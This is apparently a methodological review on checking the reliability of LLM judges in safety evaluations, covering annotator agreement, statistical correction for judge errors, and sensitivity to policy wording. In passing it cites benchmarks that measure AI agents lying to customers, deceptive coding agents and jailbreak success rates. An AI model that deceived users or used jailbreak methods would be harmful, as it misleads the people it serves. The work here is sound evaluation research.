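In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, two researchers agreed on 91 of 100 responses, and a third settled the other nine. The chosen judge, Kimi K2.6, matched the final labels on 94 responses, slightly fewer than the two researchers' average of 95.5. Because the labels were yes-or-no, the final label in each of the nine disputes matched one of the two researchers, which adds an average of 4.5 matches each to the 91 they shared. The judge's 94 therefore doesn't show that it was more reliable than a researcher, even though it is higher than 91.

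### Anchoring

People who see a suggested answer before making a judgement tend to end up closer to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. For this reason, annotators in a validation sample should not see the LLM's label, and Jia and colleagues consulted the judge's labels only after their annotators had finished.

In *AICompanionBench*, one annotator and 20 LLMs categorised the same 2,123 conversations, with the annotator blind to the models' labels. Kappa between the annotator's labels and the most common LLM label was 0.59. To make the labels more reliable, the annotator then reviewed and revised them while looking at the models' predictions. *AICompanionBench* uses the revised labels as the reference for scoring the same 20 LLMs, and GPT-4o has the highest accuracy, about 86%.

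If an annotator and the LLMs initially disagree about 300 of 1,000 conversations, and the annotator adopts the LLMs' label for 150 of them on a second look, agreement rises from 70% to 85%. The rise is the same whether those 150 changes corrected the annotator's slips or replaced sound judgements with confident-looking LLM mistakes. Reviewing only the mismatches also leaves in place any errors that the annotator and the LLMs share.

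Model predictions can help find slips, so the second look was reasonable, but its results should not have been used to score the models that supplied the predictions. A second annotator could have relabelled the disputed conversations without knowing which label came from the LLMs. Without that check, the kappa of 0.59 from before the second look is better evidence of how well the models match a human reader than the accuracies computed after it.

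### Fixing the prompt before the check

Teams usually improve an LLM's prompt by looking at items the LLM got wrong. If they then report its agreement with the human labels on the same sample, the figure will be too high, because they have fitted the prompt to that sample. They can avoid this by splitting the human-labelled items into a development set, for adjusting the prompt, and a held-out set that nobody uses until the prompt is final.

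KnownLieBench is the clearest example of this kind of check. Two annotators labelled 30 development items and, after the team had finalised the prompt, 30 held-out items. The held-out items came from experimental conditions that the development set did not cover. To qualify as a judge, a model needed a kappa of at least 0.70 with the human consensus on both sets, and people could reject no more than 15% of its "lie" labels. Of the five models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed.

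The sample size is a bigger weakness than the design. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed with a kappa of 0.64 on the development items, then scored 1.00 on the held-out ones. All five judges did better on the held-out set, so it was probably easier, but much of Gemini's improvement is the chance variation expected with 30 items. With two equally common labels, four disagreements in 30 give a kappa of 0.73 and five give 0.67, so a judge can pass or fail because of one item.

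When the team had the candidates regrade a larger set of conversations, the threshold was a rough guide to how closely their results matched GPT-5.1's. GPT-5.4 mini, which had failed, differed from GPT-5.1 by 27 percentage points on how often customers detected a lie. But on how often agents lied, Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from GPT-5.1 by only 3.4 points, less than the 6.8 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had passed.

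Choosing the best of several judges on a sample tends to inflate the winner's score, as adjusting a prompt on it does. *SWE-DeceptionBench* compared three models on its 100 human-labelled items and reports the winner's score on those same items. If all three judges had a true agreement rate of 91% with human labels and made unrelated mistakes, the best of them would score about 93% on average by luck. Scoring the winner on a fresh human-labelled sample would remove this advantage.

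### Errors that LLMs share

A vote among several LLMs leaves very few wrong labels if the models make unrelated mistakes. Suppose five LLMs each mislabel 10% of items and, as in BabelSafe, the team keeps an item only if at least four agree. Four or more will be wrong on about one item in 2,200, so roughly 0.05% of the retained labels will be wrong.

Now suppose that half of each model's errors come from items that mislead all five models, for example because they all treat a quoted threat as a real one. Each model is still wrong on 10% of items, but on 5% of items all five are wrong together, and those items pass the filter with a unanimous vote. About 5% of the retained labels are now wrong, a hundred times as many as before, and the votes can't distinguish them from correct labels. Adding more models with the same weakness would not remove these errors.

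The evidence suggests that real LLMs share errors, though it doesn't show how many. Jia and colleagues report that four LLM judges mostly agreed with each other on more than 85% of episodes, while people agreed with each other on 80.0% and with the main judge on 78.1%. They take the agreement among LLMs as evidence that the judgements are stable and reliable. It does support stability, but models that match each other more often than they match people may share habits that people lack. The comparison is loose because the human figures come from a much smaller set of episodes.

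In Huang and colleagues' second check, the accuracy of LLM judges from three companies dropped to between 65% and 70% on flattery. A majority vote of three judges that are each right two-thirds of the time would be right only 74% of the time, even if their mistakes were unrelated.

Disagreement between LLMs is more informative than agreement. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compares four LLM judges on 600 responses and finds that pairs of them agree on 70% to 90%. If each response has one correct label, at least one of two judges that disagree on 30% of responses must be wrong on 15% or more. High agreement doesn't show that judges are accurate, because they can make the same errors. To find the errors that a whole panel of LLMs shares, people have to label some of the items on which the panel was unanimous.

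### The Alternative Annotator Test

None of these checks has an agreed pass mark. An LLM that matches people 78% of the time may be poor on one task and as good as any person on another. The Alternative Annotator Test, from Calderon and colleagues, turns the comparison into a yes-or-no decision by asking whether the LLM represents a group of annotators about as well as one of its own members does. It needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items, and works as follows for categories such as safe and unsafe:

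1. Set one annotator aside. On each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators whose label the LLM matches, and the share whose label the excluded annotator matches.
2. Find the proportion of items on which the LLM's share is at least as high as the excluded annotator's (ρ_LLM), and the proportion on which the excluded annotator's is at least as high as the LLM's (ρ_human). Ties count towards both.
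3. Test the null hypothesis that ρ_LLM ≤ ρ_human − ε. The allowance ε reflects the fact that people cost more, so the LLM may be slightly worse and still be the better choice. A paired t-test decides whether the data reject the hypothesis.
4. Repeat for every annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of annotators for whom the test rejected the null hypothesis. The LLM passes if this is at least 0.5.

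Suppose that, out of 100 items, the LLM represents the other annotators better than annotator A does on 12, worse on 15 and equally well on 73. Then ρ_LLM is 0.85 and ρ_human is 0.88. The LLM beats annotator A with ε at 0.2 (p = 0.0008) but not with ε at 0.1 (p = 0.09). Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. A larger ε for experts makes economic sense because they are expensive, but it gives an LLM the most leeway on tasks that a team has decided need an expert.

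They tried six LLMs with four prompting methods on ten datasets, ranging from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. At least one combination of LLM and prompting method passed on nine of the ten. The task closest to safety was judging the emotional support that LLMs gave to queer young people. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed on this task, while two Gemini 1.5 models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral failed.

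An LLM can pass the test even when it disagrees with the majority label on most items. On a task about the relationship between pairs of words, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the majority label on only 39% of items but passed because people agreed with each other on only 33%. On comparisons of chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% but failed against all three experts. This may be partly because each expert had labelled only about 82 items, and a small sample makes it hard to reject the null hypothesis.

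#### Its assumptions, and a successor

The test uses the annotators' collective view as the best available substitute for the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their scoring reproduces the majority vote. An LLM therefore scores higher when it repeats the majority's mistakes than when it labels those items correctly. The items must also be a random sample of those the LLM will label.

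Rare behaviours are a serious problem for the basic version. Suppose three annotators correctly label 100 items, five of them unsafe, and an LLM answers "safe" every time. The LLM ties with each annotator on 95 items and loses on five, so ρ_LLM is 0.95 and ρ_human is 1. With ε at 0.1, the difference is small enough that the LLM counts as beating all three annotators (p = 0.012 each, still significant after the correction). It passes with a perfect winning rate despite detecting none of the unsafe items. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for imbalanced labels, which safety teams would need.

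The test compares individual annotators, but crowdsourced datasets often spread the items over many people who each label a few. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) say in *AltRA-Test* that the older test requires the same annotators on every item, and they found that 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet this requirement. Their replacement needs only three or more human labels per item, from any annotators. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws a panel of human labels for each, replaces one label in each panel with the LLM's and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. Under the default setting for panels of three, the LLM passes if the swap raises disagreement (one minus alpha) by less than 10%, after allowing for sampling error.

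Alpha corrects for chance, so the always-safe LLM in the example above clearly fails this version. Three perfect annotators have an alpha of 1, and replacing one of them with the LLM cuts it to 0.48.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on text, images, audio and video, and found that about 100 items were often enough for the test. With one standard prompt, the LLMs passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best of five prompting methods for each pairing, they passed in 47%. Both rates are lower than the older figure of nine datasets out of ten, mainly because that figure counted a dataset as a success if just one LLM passed. The newer test can't detect errors that the LLM shares with the annotators.

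### Whether matching an average annotator is enough

Both tests arguably set the bar too low for safety work. When people did the labelling, dataset builders seldom relied on one person per item. If three annotators are each right 85% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right 94% of the time. An LLM that is only as accurate as one of them, and labels the dataset alone, gets 15% of the labels wrong instead of 6%. Its mistakes are also more likely to follow a pattern, which a detector trained on those labels can learn.

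*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) distinguishes whether an LLM can stand in for an individual annotator from whether research conclusions drawn from its labels will hold. A small error rate can reverse a comparison between two models if the errors fall mostly on one of them.

Calderon and colleagues describe the winning rate threshold of 0.5 as adjustable and suggest a stricter one where the stakes are high. Their variant for a single expert lets a team compare the LLM with someone better than average. A team could also set ε to zero. These changes make the test stricter, but it still measures average performance over all items, so an LLM could pass and still miss most cases of one dangerous category. A team would need to check that category separately to find the problem.

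The stronger defence of using human performance as the standard is that a stricter test needs a reference more reliable than the annotators, which often doesn't exist. KnownLieBench has something close to such a reference, because a written policy and a customer's record establish what the company owes, and researchers can check a judge's label against them. Nobody has an equivalent record for flattery or manipulation, so a stricter test there means paying several experts to label the categories where a missed case would do the most harm.

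## Correcting results for known labelling errors

Researchers can use a human-labelled sample to estimate how often an LLM misses unsafe items and how often it flags safe ones. From these error rates and the LLM's labels, they can estimate the share of items that people would have labelled unsafe if they had labelled the whole dataset. The correction doesn't change individual labels, so it doesn't repair a training set.

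### Sensitivity, specificity and J

Sensitivity, also called recall, is here the share of truly unsafe items that the judge labels unsafe. Specificity is the share of truly safe items that it labels safe. In practice, "truly" means according to the human labels.

The judge's "unsafe" labels consist of unsafe items it caught and safe items it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

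Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

The quantity in the first pair of brackets is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe items equally often. Solving for the true rate gives the correction formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

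true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / J

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so J is 0.75. If it labels 12.5% of responses unsafe, the corrected rate is (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 10%. The raw rate is too high because safe responses are so common that false alarms outnumber misses. If 40% of responses were unsafe, the same judge would label only 35% unsafe. False alarms and misses cancel out when the true rate is 20%.

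### A check on 270 responses

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus on harmful requests in English and Hausa that referred to the past, present or future. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 933 of the 1,440 responses (64.8%) unsafe. Two experts then annotated a sample of 270.

The paper reports that the judge matched the human labels on 234 responses, with a precision of 94.4%, a "false positive rate" of 3.7% and a "false negative rate" of 9.6%. These two rates correspond to 10 and 26 responses out of 270, which together make up exactly the 36 mismatches. They are therefore shares of all the responses, not one minus specificity and one minus sensitivity. With 10 false positives, the reported precision allows between 167 and 170 true positives, and only 167 also gives the paper's kappa of 0.692:

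| | Experts: unsafe | Experts: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 167 | 10 | 177 |
| Judge: safe | 26 | 67 | 93 |
| Total | 193 | 77 | 270 |

Said and Sani present the kappa as agreement between the two experts. But this table comparing the judge with the experts gives the same value to three decimal places, so the kappa very probably measures the judge's agreement with the experts. If so, nobody has reported how well the experts agreed with each other.

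Sensitivity is 167/193, or 86.5%, specificity is 67/77, or 87.0%, and J is 0.735. Within the sample, the formula raises the unsafe rate from 65.6% to 71.5%, which only reproduces the experts' count of 193 out of 270. The formula is more useful for the full run, where it raises the rate from 64.8% to 70.4%.

Putting the paper's 3.7% and 9.6% into the formula gives the right result, 70.5%, only by luck. For example, Claude 4.5 Opus had an uncorrected rate of 23.3% unsafe answers to the Hausa requests about the future. Correcting this with the proper error rates gives 14.1%, while using the paper's figures gives 22.6%.

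Said and Sani call their unsafe rates conservative lower bounds because the judge missed more violations than it wrongly flagged. This is right for the run as a whole, but with these error rates, the two kinds of error cancel out when the true unsafe rate is about 49%. Below that, the judge's figure tends to be too high.

Correction can also produce impossible results. Gemini 3 Pro gave unsafe answers to 91.7% of English requests about the past, which the formula corrects to 107%. This could be chance, since the group has only 60 responses, or the judge may have caught a larger share of violations in this group than in the whole sample.

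*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) contains a larger discrepancy. Its judges passed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, yet the reported unsafe rate under attack is 18.65%. Judges with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, so the formula gives an impossible corrected unsafe rate of −42%. Either the error rates don't hold for the whole run or they are percentages of a different total, as in the Hausa study. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise.

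### Why precision alone is not enough

Some researchers multiply the judge's rate by its precision instead. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) does this for jailbreak attacks, which usually count as successful if the judge flags any one of many attempts. In one comparison, the attack that looked best came last after the correction.

False positives are especially damaging when jailbreak attempts are repeated. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false success in K independent attempts as 1 − (1 − f)^K, where f is the judge's false positive rate. If f is 1%, the chance is 60% after 90 attempts.

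However, multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't add back the violations that the judge missed. On Said and Sani's sample, it would lower the unsafe rate from 65.6% to 61.9%, although the experts found a rate of 71.5%.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

A corrected rate is uncertain because the judge's error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate its variance as:

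variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed rate among n judged items, θ is the corrected rate, q₀ is specificity and q₁ is sensitivity. The human-labelled sample has m₀ safe and m₁ unsafe items. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, with small adjustments that make it more reliable for small samples. In simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 human-labelled ones, this interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval based on the raw judge labels almost never contained the true rate, except when that rate was one of a few values.

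For Said and Sani's full run, this method gives an interval from 64% to 77%. The raw labels would give 62% to 67%, which is narrower but doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. About three quarters of the variance in the corrected rate comes from the 270 human labels, so running the judge on thousands more responses would narrow the interval very little.

The experts' labels alone give 71.5%, with a margin of 5.4 points either way. The corrected rate has a margin of 6.6 points, so adding the judge's labels in this way made the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is worthwhile. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and judge labels are unlimited, their result gives the following ranges:

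| Sensitivity and specificity | True rates at which correction is more precise than human labels alone |
|---|---|
| 85% | None |
| 87% | 29% to 71% |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |

A behaviour found in 5% of responses falls outside even the last range. Lee and colleagues examined seven judges on pairwise comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

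Lee and colleagues also suggest shortening the interval by choosing how many safe and unsafe items to include in the human-labelled sample. Nobody knows which items are unsafe until someone has labelled them, so teams often select items by the judge's label instead. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) balanced 400 of its 600 validation items between those the automated evaluator had labelled jailbroken and those it had not.

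A sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses needs reweighting before it is used to calculate sensitivity. Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses, 900 of them correctly, and misses 180 unsafe ones among the rest. Its sensitivity is 900/1,080, or 83%. A sample of 200 flagged and 200 unflagged responses would contain about 180 unsafe responses that the judge caught and 4 that it missed, for an apparent sensitivity of 98%. Weighting each half by its share of the dataset brings the figure back to 83%.

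The formula extends to more than two labels, but it needs the probability of mistaking each label for each of the others. With 14 mutually exclusive categories, there are 182 error rates to estimate, and a few hundred human labels would be too few to estimate many of them with any precision. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories or assuming that only some of these mistakes occur.

### Prediction-powered inference

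Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the average error directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Applied to an unsafe rate, their method has three steps:

1. Calculate the judge's unsafe rate on the items that have no human label.
2. On the human-labelled items, subtract the human unsafe rate from the judge's.
3. Subtract this difference from the rate in step 1.

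In the Hausa study, the judge labelled 756 of the 1,170 responses without human labels unsafe, or 64.6%. On the 270 human-labelled responses, the judge's unsafe rate was 5.9 percentage points lower than the human rate, and adding that difference gives a corrected estimate of 70.5%. The method also works for medians and regression coefficients, and it requires no assumptions about how the judge makes errors.

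A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge's labels get. If they track the human labels poorly, the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. Treating the 270 responses as a simple random sample, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Unsafe rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labels, uncorrected | 64.8% | ±2.5 points |
| Human labels alone | 71.5% | ±5.4 points |
| Correction formula | 70.4% | ±6.6 points |
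| Prediction-powered inference | 70.5% | ±5.1 points |
| PPI++ | 71.0% | ±4.2 points |

Theory predicts this order for the three corrected estimates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction formula in large samples if the human-labelled items are a random sample of the whole. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any such method can be.

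The older formula has an advantage when the human-labelled sample comes from a different source than the data being measured. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 87%, and its errors were measured on a set where half the items were unsafe. On that set, misses and false alarms cancel out, so the average error is zero. On traffic where 10% of items are unsafe, the judge will flag 20.4%. Prediction-powered inference in its basic form subtracts the average error of zero and leaves the estimate at 20.4%, while the older formula recovers the correct 10%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and prefer the older formula for this reason. The formula still requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same on both sets of data.

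### How many human labels a judge can save

PPI++ made the 270 expert labels about as informative as 450 would have been without a judge. More judge labels would raise that figure, but only up to a limit. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased method can multiply the effective number of human labels by more than 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between judge and human labels. For the Hausa study this limit is 1.95, so even with unlimited judge labels, the 270 expert labels could be as informative as at most about 530.

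Their main theorem shows that when a judge is no better than the model it grades, the factor is at most two, so the judge can save at most half of the human labels. For a safety score, this applies when the judge agrees with people no more often than the model gives safe responses. That condition easily holds when unsafe behaviour is rare. If 95% of responses are safe, a judge that agrees with people 95% of the time makes as many mistakes as there are unsafe responses, and estimating how many mistakes it makes takes nearly as much human work as counting the unsafe responses.

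Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are unsafe, and a judge catches 40 of them but also flags 40 safe ones. The judge agrees with the human labels 95% of the time, yet adding its labels improves the estimate of the unsafe rate by at most as much as having 1.6 times as many human labels.

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues found possible gains above two only when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot conversation, the gains stayed below two. They did slightly better by using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers.

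The theorem allows larger gains when judging is much easier than the task itself. This may be the case in KnownLieBench, where the judge can check a reply against a written policy and a customer's record. Stratified sampling can also help, though Dorner and colleagues found that it rarely raised the gain above two for the strongest models.

### Error rates that differ between models

A judge that agrees closely with human labels can still misidentify which of two models is safer. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 95% agreement can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 5 points. If it overstates one model's score and understates the other's, it can reverse a true gap of nearly 10 points.

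Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them for every model takes less work than measuring them separately for each. In a comparison of two models, the false positives then cancel out, and the corrected gap is the observed gap divided by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Dividing by J also enlarges any part of the gap that arises because the judge's error rates differ between the two models.

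Suppose two models each give unsafe responses 20% of the time. The judge has a specificity of 60% for both, but its sensitivity is 90% for the first model and 70% for the second, perhaps because the second phrases harmful advice more subtly. It labels 50% of the first model's responses unsafe and 46% of the second's. A team that measured the judge's errors only on the first model would correct both results using a J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) of 0.5. It would then report a gap of 8 points, twice the raw gap, even though the true rates are equal.

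Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, demonstrates this on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with an answer key. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct one. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The estimates of that lead, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

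| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Formula, errors measured on Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Formula, errors measured on each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, errors measured on each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

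The raw labels put the wrong model ahead. Applying the same correction to both models made this error much larger and gave an interval that excluded the right answer. J was 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's responses but only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's. Measuring the labelling errors separately for each model fixed the misplaced confidence, but with J so low, the formula's intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

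A low J can also make the estimate for a single model badly wrong. Mistral Large had a J of 0.14 on Gemma's answers to law questions, and it put Gemma's accuracy at 72% when the true figure was 33%.

Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether the difference in J is close to zero. This check detects the biology failure but not every failure. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, and the intervals for those gaps excluded zero.

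The error rates of safety judges also vary by subject. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the automated evaluator missed 33% of human-identified jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. Correcting both results with the same sensitivity would make biology look safer than it is. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers an estimator that lets error rates vary between parts of the data, but each part then needs enough human labels of its own.

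Said and Sani found signs of the same problem when GPT-4o rejudged 150 responses. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rated 40% of Claude 4.5 Opus's responses safe, but Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe and GPT-4o only 18%. Said and Sani suspect that the Gemini judge favours models from its own family. If so, the pooled error rates understate how often Gemini 3 Pro was unsafe. Its ranking would not change, because it already had the highest unsafe rate.

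### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods assume the human label is correct. Angelopoulos and colleagues call such labels "gold-standard", and Lee and colleagues assume that annotators either agree or settle their differences by a fixed procedure.

If the human labels are wrong, the correction reproduces their errors. Suppose 10% of responses are unsafe and people label 95% of both safe and unsafe responses correctly. They will call 14% of responses unsafe, and a perfect correction of the judge's labels will also give 14%. The confidence interval doesn't reflect this error, and having the same people label more items only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

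Human mistakes also distort the judge's measured error rates, because a judge that repeats them looks more accurate than one that avoids them.

When more than one label is defensible, there may be no single true rate to recover. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the distribution of human judgements instead, but their formula does not do this.

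## Whether an LLM annotator applies a rule consistently

The corrections for labelling errors assume that an LLM makes mistakes at the same rate on the human-labelled sample as on the rest of the data. This assumption can fail even when the items are similar, because the labels also depend on the prompt. An LLM annotator is consistent if rewording the codebook without changing its meaning doesn't change the label it gives an item.

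An LLM can often agree with people and still apply a rule inconsistently. Suppose an LLM matches people's labels on 900 of 1,000 items, then changes 80 of its labels when someone rewords the policy without changing its meaning. If it loses 40 matches and gains 40, it still matches people on 900 items, but 8% of its labels depended on the wording. A consistent LLM can also be inaccurate. One that always answered "safe" would be perfectly consistent, so a good test also checks that the labels change when the policy becomes stricter or more lenient.

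### Rewording a policy without changing its meaning

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran both kinds of test on LLMs that judge whether an AI agent behaved safely. They drew 300 agent records from the benchmark ASSEBench and 200 from the benchmark R-Judge. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500, and Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash judged 200 to 300 each. All four are small, cheap models. The policy listed six kinds of violation, such as helping with illegal activity or sharing user data without authorisation.

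Another LLM rewrote the policy by changing the syntax, substituting synonyms or moving exceptions to the front, none of which should affect the verdict. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including the strength of the obligation, the exceptions and the default verdict in uncertain cases. A rewrite passed as equivalent only if all three found all six points unchanged. About 97% passed the first time, and the team regenerated the rest until they passed.

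The standard is strict, but some of the rewrites may differ slightly in meaning. In one example, a synonym rewrite changed "verified authorization" to "confirmed consent". A company can authorise an agent to share a customer's data without the customer's consent, so a judge could reasonably treat the two differently.

LLMs can also give different answers to an identical prompt, even at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness. To allow for this, Weng and colleagues ran the original prompt three times on each record and measured how often two runs disagreed. They then subtracted this baseline:

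excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change between identical runs

The baseline makes a large difference. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after a rewrite, which looks bad, but it changed 6.8% when nothing in the prompt had changed. The table gives the results for the four small judges and for GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger model that judged 200 records:

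| Judge | Change between identical runs | Excess: new syntax | Excess: synonyms | Excess: exceptions moved | Excess: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

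Weng and colleagues summarise the effect as up to 9.1%, which is DeepSeek's figure when exceptions were moved. Gemini's figure for new syntax is higher, at 10.4%. The combined excess is statistically significant for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini. Gemini also gave unreadable answers to 153 of 735 rewritten prompts, and counting those as flips would raise its combined rate to 26.6%.

GPT-5.6-sol showed no excess flips. Its slightly negative figures may come from the method, which compares the verdict after a rewrite with the majority verdict of the three original runs. That majority is steadier than any single run, so subtracting the full baseline probably removes a little too much.

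In one case, an agent had republished an article from a public-health website. DeepSeek labeled the record safe under the original policy and under the version with new syntax. It labeled the same record unsafe under the other two rewrites, and its stated reason was that the agent had not checked that it could use copyrighted text. That objection is arguable, but it appeared under only two of the four wordings of the same rule.

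### Flips on clear and ambiguous items

Some instability is understandable on items that could reasonably be labelled either way. To identify such items, Weng and colleagues used the strict and lenient labels in ASSEBench, a benchmark that Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) built in *AgentAuditor* to test LLM judges. Experts labelled each record safe or unsafe and flagged borderline cases. They then relabelled the flagged records in the benchmark's safety part, which has 1,476 records, once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a record ambiguous if its strict and lenient labels differ and clear if they match. About 10% are ambiguous.

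Luo and colleagues deliberately favoured borderline cases when they selected records, so the 10% figure is not an estimate of how common ambiguity is in agent records. The paired labels also capture only ambiguity about how strict to be, though people can disagree about other things, for example what the agent did. The experts never relabelled the unflagged records, so "clear" often means only that nobody had flagged the record.

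The choice between strict and lenient labels can change a judge's score considerably. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was 68.0% accurate against the strict labels and 82.6% against the lenient ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83.5% and 74.1%. If a judge's answers stay fixed, changing 10% of the labels can move its accuracy by at most 10 points. Gemini's scores differ by 14.6 points, so either more than 10% of the labels differ or the two test runs differed in some other way.

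Weng and colleagues sampled 150 clear and 150 ambiguous records. They call a changed verdict, or flip, unreasonable if the record was clear and the policy had been reworded without changing its meaning. Unreasonable flips made up 18% (GPT-5.4-mini) to 43% (DeepSeek) of the small judges' flips, and 31% of the flips by the larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol. Weng and colleagues conclude that even the larger judge has a problem with policy wording.

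The 31% is weak evidence for this because it is a share of all flips, including those that would have happened with no rewrite. If a judge's flips were completely random, about 40% (3/5 × 2/3) would count as unreasonable, because three of the five rewrites in this calculation were equivalent (the other two deliberately changed the policy slightly) and most judges' samples had 100 clear and 50 ambiguous ASSEBench records. GPT-5.6-sol is below 40% and had no excess flips, so its unreasonable flips are probably ordinary variation between runs. This variation is still a defect in an annotator, but clearer wording would not necessarily fix it, though taking the majority of several runs might.

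The excess flip rates are better evidence about the small judges. They were 2.7% on clear records and 3.8% on ambiguous ones for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% and 4.0% for Claude, and 3.7% and 3.3% for DeepSeek. Removing the ambiguous items from a dataset would therefore do little to reduce the effect of wording on its labels.

### Making the policy stricter or more lenient

Weng and colleagues also wrote two policies covering the same six kinds of violation, a strict one with an instruction to answer "unsafe" when in doubt and a lenient one with an instruction to lean towards "safe". Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of each small judge's verdicts and 59% of GPT-5.6-sol's. Of the 516 changes across all five judges, 515 went from unsafe to safe.

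The judges clearly respond to what a policy means. The largest excess from an equivalent rewrite was about 10%, and most were far smaller. These figures, from Weng and colleagues, don't support their claim that the judges respond to meaningless changes with "comparable strength".

The small judges' large response to the lenient policy may be a bigger concern. They changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts even on clear records, where the strict and lenient human labels were the same. The comparison with human labels is loose because the ASSEBench experts used different definitions of strict and lenient, but it suggests that telling an LLM what to do when in doubt can change its labels much more than it would change an expert's.

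Even adding irrelevant version numbers and review notes to the policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of the small judges' verdicts, before correcting for variation between runs. Of these 43 changes, 35 went from safe to unsafe. Changes mostly in one direction don't fully cancel out, so they can badly distort the measured rate of a rare behaviour. If 4% of responses are labelled unsafe and the added text moves another 3% from safe to unsafe, the measured rate rises to 7%.

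### One rule or fifty-seven

Most codebooks contain several rules, and an LLM may interpret a rule differently when it appears among others. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six LLM judges, 500 conversations and 57 short rules adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. Each judge decided whether a response broke any rule in the full set and, in separate calls, whether it broke each rule alone. A judge that finds a violation of one rule alone should also find a violation when given the full set.

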